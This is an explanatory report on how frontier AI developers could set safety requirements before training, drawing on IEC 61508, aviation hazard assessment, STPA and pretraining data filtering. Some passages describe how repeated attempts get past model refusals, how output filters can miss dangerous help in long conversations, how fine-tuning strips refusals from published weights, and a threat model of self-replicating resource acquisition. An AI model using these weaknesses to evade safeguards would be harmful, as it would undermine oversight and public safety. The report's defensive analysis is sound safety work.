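# Setting safety requirements for frontier AI models before training, using capability forecasts

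## Hazard analysis before design, and how a frontier model is built

Functional safety is the part of a plant's or machine's safety that depends on protective functions working correctly, such as the trip that shuts off a chemical reactor's feed when the pressure climbs. Engineers first look for the ways the equipment could hurt someone, then decide how much risk is tolerable and write down what the protection must achieve before they design it.

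Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, work in something closer to the reverse order. A developer picks a training recipe (how much computing power, which data, which training methods), runs it for weeks or months, and then tests what the resulting model can do. If the model can help someone make a biological weapon, the developer finds out after training it. To set safety requirements first, the developer would need to know enough about a model that does not exist yet. The proposed way to get this knowledge is a *capability forecast*, a prediction made before training of what the model will be able to do.

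The basic vocabulary is older than AI. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), uses the definitions in the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51. A *hazard* is a "potential source of harm". A *risk* combines the probability of the harm with its severity. A tank of chlorine is always a hazard, but the risk depends on how likely a leak is and how many people would breathe the gas. A *safety requirement* is a written statement of what must be true of a system, or of how people build and use it, to keep a hazard's risk tolerable.

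### From hazard to requirement in IEC 61508

The usual template is IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector* (Fowler, 2022) calls it probably the most widely accepted generic standard of its kind. The standard divides a system's life into sixteen phases, and the first five produce the requirements. A hypothetical chemical reactor, with made-up figures, shows how these five phases fit together.

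In the first phase, *concept*, the engineers gather facts about the "equipment under control" (the dangerous thing itself), its ordinary control system and its surroundings. For the reactor, these facts cover the chemistry, the vessel's pressure limit, what the temperature controller does and who works nearby. In the next phase, *overall scope definition*, the engineers decide what the analysis will cover. They might include anything that could burst the vessel and leave out the lorries that deliver the ingredients.

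In *hazard and risk analysis* the engineers study the reactor and its controller with no added protection. Fowler insists on this because parts of the transport sector analyse failures of the safety system instead. The analysis must cover normal operation, faults, foreseeable misuse and deliberate attack. Suppose the engineers find that a cooling failure can set off a runaway reaction, which bursts the vessel and kills an operator. With only the ordinary controller, this would happen about once in ten years. That is roughly 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour, close to the lowest rate they may assume. To claim that an ordinary control function fails dangerously less than 10⁻⁵ times an hour, they would have to treat the control system as a safety system too, and meet the standard's requirements for one.

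*Overall safety requirements* come fourth, and each has two halves. One half states what the protection must do, without stating how: keep the vessel's pressure below its limit. The other half fixes how much the protection must reduce the risk. If the tolerable rate for a fatal burst is once in 20,000 years, the protection may fail on at most this fraction of the occasions when the reactor needs it:

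$$\frac{1/20{,}000}{1/10} = 0.0005$$

That is a two-thousandfold reduction. The tolerable rate in the example, once in 20,000 years, is plausible because it falls between two limits used in the UK nuclear industry. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites these limits: a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

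In the fifth phase, *allocation*, the engineers assign the requirement to particular systems. The standard has four grades of dependability for a safety function, called safety integrity levels (SILs). For protection that the plant rarely needs, the bands are as follows.

| Level | Probability of dangerous failure when needed | Risk reduction, at most |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 100-fold |
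| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1,000-fold |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10,000-fold |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 100,000-fold |

An electronic trip that provides all the risk reduction needs SIL 3. If a mechanical relief valve independently prevents nine bursts in ten, the trip needs to reduce the risk only two-hundredfold, which is SIL 2. The SIL determines how rigorously engineers must design, build and check the trip.

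A reliable trip can still be the wrong trip, and Fowler puts this into a formula. Write $\delta R_{max}$ for the risk reduction that the safety function would deliver if it never failed, $\delta R_{l}$ for what is lost when it fails to act, and $\delta R_{c}$ for the new risk it creates by acting wrongly, for instance by closing the cooling valve. The actual reduction is

$$\delta R_{act} = \delta R_{max} - \delta R_{c} - \delta R_{l}$$

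Reliability engineering deals with the last two terms. It cannot establish whether the plant is safe, because that also depends on how large the unprotected risk was and how much of it the function could remove if it worked perfectly. The unprotected risk is often hard to estimate, so the standard lets engineers set a tolerable rate for the hazardous event instead, though they still have to know what the event is and what it would do to people.

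In hazard analysis before design, the analysis comes before the design of the protection. The engineers must already know the dangerous equipment, at least on paper, as they do when a planned reactor has a known chemistry and pressure limit. With a frontier model, the dangerous equipment is the model itself, which training has yet to produce.

### The standard's new edition

The five phases first appeared in the first edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1998). The second edition, from IEC (2010), remains in force. IEC's 2025 draft of a third edition, sent to national committees for a vote that February, keeps all five phases under the same clause numbers. The third edition was still unpublished in mid-November 2026. IEC's 2026 catalogue entry lists 13 November as the closing date for voting on the final text, and The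 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, an undated page from an industry group, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

The revision clarifies how the standard applies to artificial intelligence, human factors and security. It limits the related requirements to the hazard and risk analysis and refers to outside guidance for the rest. For AI, it uses "software technology classes", which grade how far engineers can justify a technology against established safety principles. The draft's scope covers class I software without extra requirements, and class II software with extra requirements from a companion specification. For class III, it allows integrity levels for the hardware that runs the software, but its scope clause provides no route for the software itself. These changes leave the order of the phases as it was and don't help with equipment whose properties are still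 unknown.

### Why the analysis comes first

The most obvious reason to analyze hazards before design is cost. An engineer can move a vessel on a drawing in an afternoon, but once the site is finished, the same change requires a shutdown. Changes are still cheaper during detailed design than during construction, but by then project managers resist all but minor ones because they have a schedule to keep.

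Some accident data also suggest that written requirements are a common source of failure. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, examined 34 incidents involving control systems. The trade-press article *60% of control system accidents 'are waiting to happen'* lists inadequate specification as the primary cause of 44% of them, compared with 15% for design and implementation and 15% for operation and maintenance. The sample is small and includes only systems that failed, so the figures don't show how many accidents better specifications would have prevented.

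Another reason to write requirements first is that people who write them after building something tend to describe what they have built. The IET guide discusses a version of this problem in machine learning, where data is expensive and a team may be tempted to derive the specification from whatever data it has. The guide advises starting from hazards and accident scenarios and letting the requirements determine which data to collect. The temptation is stronger for a frontier developer with a finished model and a launch date, because setting the acceptable level of a dangerous ability just above the model's score would allow the launch to go ahead.

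The reactor's safety requirement is also traceable. Anyone can follow the trip's SIL back through the two-thousandfold reduction to the hazard behind it, a burst vessel that kills one operator. If the plant changes its chemistry, the engineers know which number to revisit, and if someone wants to remove the trip to save money, they can explain what it is for. Ziosi and colleagues find traceability weak in frontier AI, where developers mostly rely on *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which stated safeguards become mandatory. These thresholds stand in for risk but don't express how likely or severe the harm would be, which makes the safeguards harder to justify and calibrate.

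In practice, requirements-first engineering is less strict than the diagram and has always involved some going back. The standard itself allows several rounds between scope and hazard analysis. Process engineers also have a detailed technique called a hazard and operability study, in which a team works through a design asking what happens if there is more flow, less flow or none. The conventional advice is to wait until the design is detailed enough to support it. Requirements written early can also be wrong. The IET guide gives the example of a rule for traffic lights, "A vehicle shall not pass a red traffic light", which fails when the signal breaks or a police officer waves traffic through. The guide also says that engineers may have to consider the intended technology while they write the top-level requirement, which is hard to reconcile with its advice to keep that requirement independent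 of the technology.

### How a frontier model is made

To plan a training run, the developer first decides how many chips to use and for how long, which fixes the total number of arithmetic operations available. The developer then divides these operations between the size of the model, counted in *parameters* (the adjustable numbers inside it), and the amount of data the model will learn from. Engineers choose the architecture and the mix of web pages, books, code and other material. At this stage they can describe the run in great detail, but the description doesn't specify what the model will be able to do, such as plan a chemical synthesis.

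*Pretraining* is the first stage and usually the largest. The model receives text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Abilities such as translating or finding bugs emerge because they help with prediction, without anyone programming them in.

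The running measure of progress is the *pretraining loss*, the model's average error in predicting text held out from training. For $N$ tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually appeared. Lower is better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08. Its *perplexity*, the exponential of the loss, is 8: on average it is as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely options. The loss is precise and cheap to measure. It is also an average over everything in the text, and an improvement on recipes counts the same as an equal improvement on virology.

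*Post-training* turns the pretrained model, which only continues text, into an assistant or an agent that carries out tasks. Developers train it on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training algorithm strengthens whatever led to success, such as code that passes its tests. The main safety tests come around the end of this stage, followed by *release*. The developer may offer the model through its own service, where it can monitor use and withdraw access, or publish the parameters for anyone to download, after which it can do neither. Staff may use the model inside the company well before release.

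A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as several hundred chemistry questions scored by the percentage answered correctly. A *capability* is something the model can do in the world, and a benchmark score is only evidence of it. How closely the score reflects the capability depends on *elicitation*, which is the use of prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing time to bring out the model's best performance. Ziosi and colleagues point out that testers may give a model fewer attempts, less computing time or weaker tools than later users will. A low score can therefore mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Capability also differs from *tendency*, which is what a model is inclined to do. For example, a model may be able to write malware but almost always decline to do so.

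### Two positions

One position is that forecasts can describe a planned model well enough to set safety requirements before training. The developer knows its computing budget and data, and can use scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier training runs, to predict the model's loss from them. It might then predict benchmark scores from the loss and hazards from the scores, and derive requirements from the hazards. The forecast need not be exact. The reactor's engineers had a list of hazards and a defensible estimate of how bad each could be, which they could have rounded up, even though they did not know when or how the cooling would fail. A developer could likewise write requirements for the top of the forecast range and accept that some safeguards will prove unnecessary.

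The opposing position is that requirements for a frontier model will always come after the model, because it is hard even to list the hazards beforehand, let alone set numbers for them. A reactor's designers know that it holds a hot, reactive mixture under pressure, whereas a developer has to find out by testing which dangerous things a general-purpose model can do, and keeps finding more as users connect it to new tools. Ziosi and colleagues lend this view some support. They question when a developer can be confident of having enough information to set safety objectives, given how readily these systems change, and they class the staging of objectives as a challenge to traditional risk management rather than a lapse in applying it. But their paper catalogues open problems and deliberately proposes no solutions, and it does not show that this problem is insoluble.

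If the second position is right, developers lose much of the benefit of the early phases. By the time they write the requirement, they have spent the computing budget, the model exists and could be stolen, and everyone involved has a reason to find it acceptable. The advantage of waiting is that they can write the requirement for an actual model. The choice between the positions depends on how large the forecast's error is compared with the gap between safeguard levels, and on how far ahead the forecast is available compared with the *lead time*, the time it takes to put a safeguard in place once the developer has decided on it.

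## Aviation's function-based hazard assessment and models without an intended function

Aircraft engineers begin their hazard analysis with even less hardware than the reactor's engineers had. They start with a list of jobs the aircraft must do, such as holding a course or stopping on the runway. For each job, they work out what would happen if the aircraft did it badly or not at all, before anyone has decided whether a computer, a hydraulic valve or a pilot will carry it out. This method, called *functional hazard assessment*, seems like the natural one to borrow for a model that doesn't exist yet, because it requires a statement of the *intended function* (what the system is for) and almost no information about the machinery.

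SAE International, an engineering standards body, sets out the method in its 2023 guideline ARP4761A. Makers of large aircraft commonly follow it to show that they meet the US rule on aircraft systems, 14 CFR 25.1309. *Research on Functional Hazard Assessment Technology of Military Aircraft* places the assessment of the whole aircraft at the start of development, where it sets the baseline for the safety design. Engineers then assess the proposed systems and, later, the finished ones.

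### Slowing an aircraft on the ground

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Functional Safety Analysis* shows the steps in a worked example, which follows one in the earlier edition of the SAE guideline. SAE's *Contiguous Aircraft/System Development Process Example* takes the same function through to the braking system of a hypothetical aircraft, the S18.

The engineers first list the aircraft's functions. The Ministry's list has six: control thrust, control flight path, determine orientation, determine heading and position, control the aircraft on the ground, and control the cabin environment. Each breaks down into smaller functions. For example, controlling the aircraft on the ground includes slowing it down.

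The engineers then ask how slowing down could go wrong. The function could be lost, leaving the aircraft with no brakes. It could also weaken, work incorrectly (the brakes pull to one side) or operate when nobody wants it to (the brakes come on during take-off). They also ask whether the crew would know about the failure, because a crew that knows can respond.

The severity of a failure's effect depends on when the failure happens, so the engineers consider each phase of a flight. An aircraft needs to slow down on the ground while taxiing, after landing and when the crew abandons a take-off. Losing the brakes at walking pace and losing them at 250 km/h get separate rows in the table.

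In certification practice, each effect then receives one of five severity classes. The class determines how rare the failure must be and how carefully engineers must develop whatever performs the function.

| Severity class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Development assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |
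| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; a few people on board die or suffer serious injury | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or extra work for the crew; possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; some discomfort | 10⁻³ | D |
| No safety effect | None | No target | E |

The *development assurance level* in the last column deals with design mistakes. A mistake in a specification or a line of code has no measurable failure rate like that of a valve wearing out, because it is present in every aircraft of the type and causes a failure only in particular circumstances. The level determines how much reviewing, testing and independent checking the developers must do, as the safety integrity level does for the reactor's trip. Each function is assigned the level required by its worst failure condition.

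The table below covers the function of slowing down on the ground. The rows on total loss come from the Ministry, and their targets come from the classes above. The rows on partial, uneven and unintended braking are illustrative, and a manufacturer would have to justify their classes.

| Failure condition | Phase | Effect | Class | Target per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss, crew unaware | Landing or abandoned take-off | Aircraft runs off the end of the runway at high speed | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ |
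| Total loss, crew unaware | Taxi | Low-speed contact with the terminal, a vehicle or another aircraft | Major | 10⁻⁵ |
| Total loss, crew aware | Landing | Crew picks a more suitable airport, alerts ground emergency services and prepares the passengers | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ |
| Total loss, crew aware | Taxi | Crew steers clear of obstacles | No safety effect | None |
| Partial loss, crew aware | Landing | Longer landing run; crew can choose a longer runway | Major | 10⁻⁵ |
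| Brakes pull to one side | Landing | Aircraft may leave the side of the runway | Hazardous or catastrophic | 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁹ |
| Brakes come on unasked | Late in take-off | Aircraft can neither take off nor stop in time | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ |

(The published table labels all four total-loss rows "unannunciated", meaning that the crew gets no warning. In two of them the crew plainly acts on a warning, so those rows must describe the other case.)

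The catastrophic rows put the whole function at level A before anyone has chosen a brake. The table also adds a requirement for a dependable warning of brake failure, because a failure before landing is one severity class worse if the crew doesn't know about it.

Engineers argue most about how to rate severity. A brake or steering failure can send an aircraft off the runway, and the severity depends on whether grass or a sea wall lies beyond the edge. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, reports that companies seeking certification consider one way of classifying these failures excessive, because system failures have caused few runway departures. The companies also fear this classification would lead to unnecessary design changes.

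### Where one in a billion comes from

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) derives the figure for catastrophic failures from a rule of thumb in US guidance. Such a failure should not be expected during the whole working life of all aircraft of one type. A modern type makes between 10⁸ and 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes each, or up to 1.5 billion hours, so the rate has to be around one in a billion per hour.

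Regulators originally reached the number by another route. Serious accidents once happened about once in a million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. If a new aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and they share that tenth equally, each one gets

$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

The figure of one hundred was a guess, but engineers can check it for an aircraft by writing out the list. They could not have divided up the total without some idea of the list's length.

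No manufacturer can demonstrate such a rate by testing. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that after *n* hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another *n* failure-free hours is only about even. Testing for a billion hours would take one aircraft around 115,000 years, and a thousand aircraft more than a century. Confidence has to come mostly from understanding how the system works, which is why the development assurance level matters so much. Given that understanding, a feasible amount of testing adds much more confidence.

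### The same table for a language model

Now suppose that a developer plans a general-purpose assistant and fills in the same form. The honest entry under "function" is *answer any request*.

| Failure condition | Mild case | Serious case |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss: the service goes down | A student waits an hour | A clinic that relies on it to sort urgent patients has no fallback |
| Partial loss: the answer is incomplete | A recipe lacks an ingredient | A medication list lacks a drug |
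| Erroneous operation: the answer is wrong | A film gets the wrong release date | A child gets the wrong dose |
| Unintended operation: the assistant acts unasked | It sends a draft email too early | It deletes a company's records |

No single severity class fits any of these rows. A requirement written for the serious case would be far too strict for a service that mostly corrects essays, while one written for the mild case would leave the child unprotected. Aviation handles such differences in severity by splitting the row by flight phase. Braking matters in only three phases, so it needs only a few rows. The assistant's rows would have to be split by who is asking and what they will do with the answer, and nobody can list all the possibilities.

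*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) traces the difficulty to the idea of deviation. Hazard analysts look for ways a system might depart from its intended behaviour. This works for conventional systems because their scope is narrow enough for people to specify that behaviour. The paper leaves to future research how the idea would apply to general-purpose AI.

The developer could make hazards easier to foresee by replacing *answer any request* with a list of narrower jobs, such as translating, writing code, summarising documents and explaining medical test results. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that when a system has a specific function, people can foresee its hazards from that function and its surroundings. They generally advise asking what a careless or malicious human in the same job could do. A narrow function also removes hazards, since a medical advice service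 doesn't need to discuss chemical weapons. But the UK Ministry of Defence warns that the assessment will miss hazards if the description of the functions leaves out the less obvious ones. In a general-purpose model, these include abilities that nobody planned, some of which users discover after release.

Even a complete list of jobs would leave out misuse. Every row in the brake table describes a failure, but a model that helps a user plan a poisoning has interpreted the request correctly and answered it well. Aircraft can also do harm while working correctly. The airliners that hijackers flew into buildings in September 2001 had working engines and controls, so a list of failed functions would not have included the attack. US regulators responded with a separate rule requiring reinforced cockpit doors.

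Safety engineering also covers harm from a system that works as designed. The Ministry includes normal performance among the conditions to examine, and car engineers analyse the "safety of the intended functionality", for example whether an automatic braking system is safe on the road when all its parts work as designed. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) objects to treating safety as a matter of getting AI to do what people want, mainly because a system that does what people want can still cause harm. It treats doing what people want as an ordinary system requirement and reserves "safety" for the harm a system causes to others, including harm that follows from the intent itself. For the poisoner's assistant, though, normal performance covers everything the model can do, so analysts still need the list.

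Another fix is to define the function as *answer any request unless the answer would be harmful*, so that helping the poisoner counts as a failure and the table covers it. But this is circular, because assessors would need to know which answers are harmful before they could fill in the rows, and they were supposed to learn that from the assessment.

The probability target doesn't transfer well either. A flight hour is a sensible unit of exposure because aircraft fly similar hours and faults don't choose their moment. If an assistant handles a billion requests a day, one dangerous answer per billion requests is one a day. Misusers also keep trying. If each attempt to get past a safeguard had an independent chance of one in a thousand, a person who tried a thousand times would succeed with probability

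$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

and could then pass on the wording that worked. McDermid and colleagues note that published tests often show attackers getting past a model's refusals tens of percent of the time, when conventional targets are one failure in a million operations or fewer. They add that whether this is acceptable depends on the context of use, which developers' safety frameworks mostly leave out.

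Engineers and researchers have proposed other starting points, and one difficult case is enough to compare three of them. A user asks a model for help with a laboratory protocol for a dangerous virus. The user may be a technician at a vaccine institute or someone who wants to release the virus, and both may type the same words.

### Assuming the uses

Car-part suppliers have a related problem, because they often develop a component before they know which car it will go into. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, lets them treat it as a *safety element out of context*. The supplier writes down assumptions about the car and about what the component will have to do, and designs to those. The carmaker later checks the assumptions against the real car. If they don't hold, the component or the car has to change.

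McDermid and colleagues liken this to testing a general-purpose model before anyone knows its applications, and they report from experience that it is hard even for simple hardware. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for cars. A car might have a motor on every wheel, one on each front wheel plus one on the rear axle, or motors only at the rear. A motor that locks up has different effects in each layout, and analysing every layout was more complicated than analysing one actual car.

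For AI models, Khlaaf proposes setting the assumptions by *operational design domain*, a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a system should work. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on a city street. A model's domain would specify the application, the people involved, the interfaces, the groups that could suffer discrimination and the assets at stake. Khlaaf's sample list has 17 application areas, and each intended use needs its own risk assessment. Khlaaf calls the risk assessment of general-purpose models "intractable" without such limits. Khlaaf draws a comparison with aviation, where regulators certify a particular design and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle.

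In the virus case, the developer might assume that trained staff use the model through their institute's account and that a biosafety officer reviews any new procedure. The developer can then use the aviation table again. If the service goes down, a technician asks a colleague. If the model gives a wrong step for killing the virus, a technician may handle a live sample believing it is harmless. That effect is serious, and the obvious requirement is that nobody relies on the step until the officer has checked it. The developer can write all of this before training because it follows from a choice about who will use the model and doesn't depend on a capability forecast.

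The assessment covers a would-be attacker only as a case in which an assumption fails. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can turn the assumption into a requirement, such as a check on the institute's identity before the model discusses certain viruses. The developer must then also confirm that the assumption holds, as the carmaker does. If it publishes the model's parameters for download, nobody confirms this. Enforcing assumptions is also commercially difficult, because general-purpose models sell when customers can find their own uses for them, and each enforced assumption rules out some of those uses.

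### Putting hazardous capabilities where the functions were

A developer who can't list everything a model is for can still list the *hazardous capabilities* it must not become good at, meaning abilities that could enable severe harm. Google DeepMind's first safety framework, as McDermid and colleagues describe it, covered four areas: a model acquiring resources to run more copies of itself, biological threats, cyberattacks and speeding up AI research. The developer treats each capability as a function and assesses how bad its effect would be.

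The resulting table is odd in the virus case because the catastrophic row is the one in which the function works correctly. The "function" is to help someone produce a dangerous virus. Total loss of that function is the safest outcome for the public, and erroneous operation may protect the public while endangering the person in the laboratory. Severity also depends on how capable the model is. A model that repeats a textbook adds little, one that helps a trained biologist past an obstacle adds more, and one that can guide a beginner through the whole process could be catastrophic. Before training, the developer therefore needs a capability forecast to determine which row applies.

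McDermid and colleagues doubt that such capabilities are failure modes, or hazards in the engineering sense. They argue that nobody can assess the benefit or risk outside an application, because a model that can gather resources by itself might use them to draw cats or to search for signs of cancer. They suggest treating these capabilities as *particular risks*, aviation's term for events that affect many systems at once. Their example is an engine that bursts and throws fragments through fuel lines, hydraulics and wiring.

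Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) made the best-documented attempt to run a hazard analysis this way, in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*. They studied Codex, an early model for writing computer code, and tested its abilities before doing the hazard analysis. They acknowledge that this order may seem counter-intuitive, but explain that a traditional risk assessment relies on existing knowledge of what a system can do and how it fails, and that this knowledge was missing for language models.

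Their tests covered the kinds of reasoning that programmers need. Codex did best on problems that fit in a single function or module. It handled two or three interdependent variables but struggled with four or more, and it failed every task that required several processes to run safely at once. The researchers then graded each hazard for severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), and for likelihood, from A (frequent) to E (improbable), and looked up what each combination required. They graded likelihood qualitatively because most of the data needed for numerical estimates didn't exist.

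One of their hazards was that a state or a group could use the model to build aerospace or weapons systems that kill people. They graded it 1E, which their scheme treats as acceptable after a management review. A 1D goes to senior management for a decision, and a 1C requires stopping operations immediately. They chose E only because Codex could not yet write code beyond narrow, tightly specified problems, a limit that coding models have long since passed. They planned to check the rating by continuing to test the model. If the team had needed the grade before training, it would have had to predict the results of those tests.

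The same analysis had different results for the more ordinary hazards. Codex tended to produce more buggy code when given buggy code, and it could write programs that treated groups of people unfairly. The team graded both hazards 2B, unacceptable without controls, and brought them to 2C with measures such as documentation and security tools. The function-based method can find these hazards because they are mistakes in a known job, completing a programmer's code. In a later critique, Khlaaf still judged the framework's categories of hazard source, such as "application" and "system design", too general for a systematic search.

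A developer could also take its list of capabilities from a catalogue. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) compiled a long one for use as a checklist in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, and warned that it is not exhaustive. A checklist makes a team less likely to forget something already known, but it doesn't show which entries will apply to the next model. The safety process the paper illustrates also begins with an already trained model.

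### Starting from the losses

*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) works backwards from the outcome. It grew out of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's argument, from the early 2000s, that accidents in complex systems often happen while every component works as it should, because of problems in how people, software and organisations control one another. Analysts therefore don't need to assume that anything has failed, which makes the method a better fit for misuse than the brake table.

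*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes four stages. First, analysts identify the losses that stakeholders consider unacceptable and the system states that could lead to them. STPA calls these states hazards, a narrower meaning than "potential source of harm". Second, analysts map who or what controls what, including the feedback each controller receives. Third, they examine how each control action could become unsafe. Finally, they examine why that would happen.

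In the virus case, the loss is mass death from a deliberate release. The hazardous state is that the service is giving useful help to someone who intends such a release. The corresponding constraint is that the service must not give such a person useful help. The controllers might include the managers who decide whether to release the model, the staff who approve accounts, and an output filter, which is a separate program that checks the model's replies. One control action is "the filter blocks a reply". The answers to STPA's four standard questions about this action follow.

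- The filter doesn't block a reply that helps an attacker.
- The filter blocks a reply that a vaccine researcher needed, which is a loss of another kind.
- The filter blocks the reply after most of it has already appeared on the user's screen.
- The filter stops checking too early in a long conversation.

In the last stage, analysts look for reasons why safeguards might fail. The filter's designers may have assumed that a dangerous request would fit into one message, or the staff who notice an attack may lack the authority to suspend a large customer. Each reason leads to a requirement. The filter must check whole conversations and withhold text until it has checked it, and a named person must be able to cut off access at any hour. These requirements don't include test scores, and a team could write all of them before training begins.

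The published trials support part of this. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to a formula that warns of blood infections in premature babies, a learning algorithm that doses insulin, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found that STPA's steps can be used for AI but need adapting, because AI systems differ in how opaque and autonomous they are and how complex their outputs can be. They also point out that STPA was developed for technologies where people agree on what counts as unsafe, whereas people disagree about many of the harms from AI. This is less of a problem for mass death than for offensive pictures, because people disagree less about it. The warning formula and the insulin doser both have a clear intended function, so only the image generators are close to the problem here. The findings are the researchers' own reflections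 on using STPA, and they show that it is workable but not that it finds more than another method would.

Mylius applied STPA to a case closer to frontier AI, a company that uses an AI agent of unknown trustworthiness for its own research. The analysis found causes that a published safety argument for the same situation had not spelled out, some technical and others involving people's judgment or the company's priorities. The earlier argument was not meant to be complete, and Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found these causes. The list of hazardous states came from an existing threat model, so the study shows how STPA traces causes but is weaker evidence that it can identify the hazards themselves. The study also covered only the period of use and assumed that the company had already finished its testing.

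A common objection to STPA is that it costs too much. Mylius responds by citing a pilot at Google on service reliability, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects behind at least four major incidents. STPA is also qualitative, so it can show that the filter must catch dangerous replies but not whether missing one in a hundred is good enough.

### What a developer can finish before training

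A developer can complete both the assumed-use analysis and STPA without a capability forecast, because the first starts from a decision about who will use the model and the second from unacceptable outcomes. Analysing hazardous capabilities as functions does need a forecast. The developer can easily write conditional requirements early, in the form "if the model can do this, these safeguards apply", as company policies with capability thresholds do, but would still need a forecast to know which safeguards to have ready when training ends.

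Without a forecast, STPA requires assuming the worst about the model, so the virus requirements above would apply equally to the largest model in the world and to a small one that can barely describe a virus. With a forecast, the developer could see which requirements to relax. Capability also affects whether the filter works, because the filter has to recognise dangerous help in whatever form the new model gives it. A filter that did this for the last model may not do it for a much more able one. Mylius therefore treats STPA as a way to find where capability thresholds are needed, and evaluation results as one of the things that keep the analysis up to date.

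Aviation regulators also give up on analysing scenarios in some cases. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on rule 25.1309, exempts certain single brake failures from the usual probability analysis because the circumstances vary too much for anyone to determine the outcome or frequency in a structured way. Instead, a design rule requires that no single failure in the brake system more than double the braked stopping distance. The FAA also exempts some evacuation equipment because it could not define suitable scenarios, and requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. Separate rules cover bursting engines, the event to which McDermid and colleagues compare hazardous capabilities. The brake rule limits the damage without anyone having to know when or why the brake will fail, but it depends on knowing how a braked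 aircraft behaves. A comparable rule for a frontier model would therefore have to concern something the developer already controls before training, such as who can access the computers that will hold the model.

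## Safety requirements that must be fixed before pretraining

For each safety requirement, it matters when the developer's last chance to set it passes and what happens if the developer misses that chance. A rule about who can access the computers doesn't help if the developer writes it after someone has copied the model, so it can't come after the model. A rule about which questions the finished assistant should refuse generally can, because the developer can still change it the week before release.

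The table sorts the main requirements by that deadline. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model that the developer saves during training, and the first capable checkpoint is the earliest one that could do serious harm. A model's parameters are usually called its *weights* in discussions of theft or publication.

| Last moment to set it | Requirement | Cost of setting it later | What a forecast helps to decide |
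|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | What the training data exclude | Training again from the start | Which subjects to exclude |
| Before the run | Size of the run | Computing time already spent | Where to stop |
| Before the run | Security of the weights | Nobody can recall a stolen copy | Which attackers to prepare for |
| Before the first capable checkpoint | Containment during testing | The tests themselves can harm outsiders | How strong the barriers must be |
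| Before the first capable checkpoint | Limits on internal use | Staff may already have connected the model to important systems | Which uses to hold back |
| Before the first capable checkpoint | Working evaluations | The developer doesn't know what it has | Which abilities to test for |
| After the model exists | Refusal training, output filters, terms of access | A later release | How much staff time to reserve |

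For the last row, waiting does little harm if the developer is willing to delay the release. Anthropic did roughly this in May 2025, when it applied stricter protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to make weapons. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the protections met a standard in the company's existing policy, and Anthropic could make that argument without a forecast because the model already existed.

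If the developer plans to publish the weights, the safeguards in the last row lose most of their value. Users can delete an output filter, and they can remove refusals by *fine-tuning*, which means training the model a little further on data they choose. The safeguards that remain are mostly those the developer built in during training, so the deadline for choosing safeguards moves to the start of the run.

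The size of the run is more flexible than its place in the table suggests, because a developer that dislikes an early checkpoint can stop training and lose only the money already spent. It can't reverse its choice of data this way, because the model has already learned from that data.

### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

No known method dependably removes a model's knowledge of a subject. *Unlearning* methods use further training that aims to disrupt the model's handling of the subject, but a modest amount of fine-tuning usually restores the knowledge. The alternative is to leave documents about the subject out of the pretraining data.

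In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on models they trained from scratch and then published. Each model was trained on 550 billion tokens, and only the choice of documents differed. The strictest filter dropped the roughly 8% of documents that contained two or more terms from a list of 6,178 specialist biology terms. In gentler versions, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. Even with the classifier, building and running the filter added less than 1% to the computation required, and the filtering itself took about a day and a half on 80 chips.

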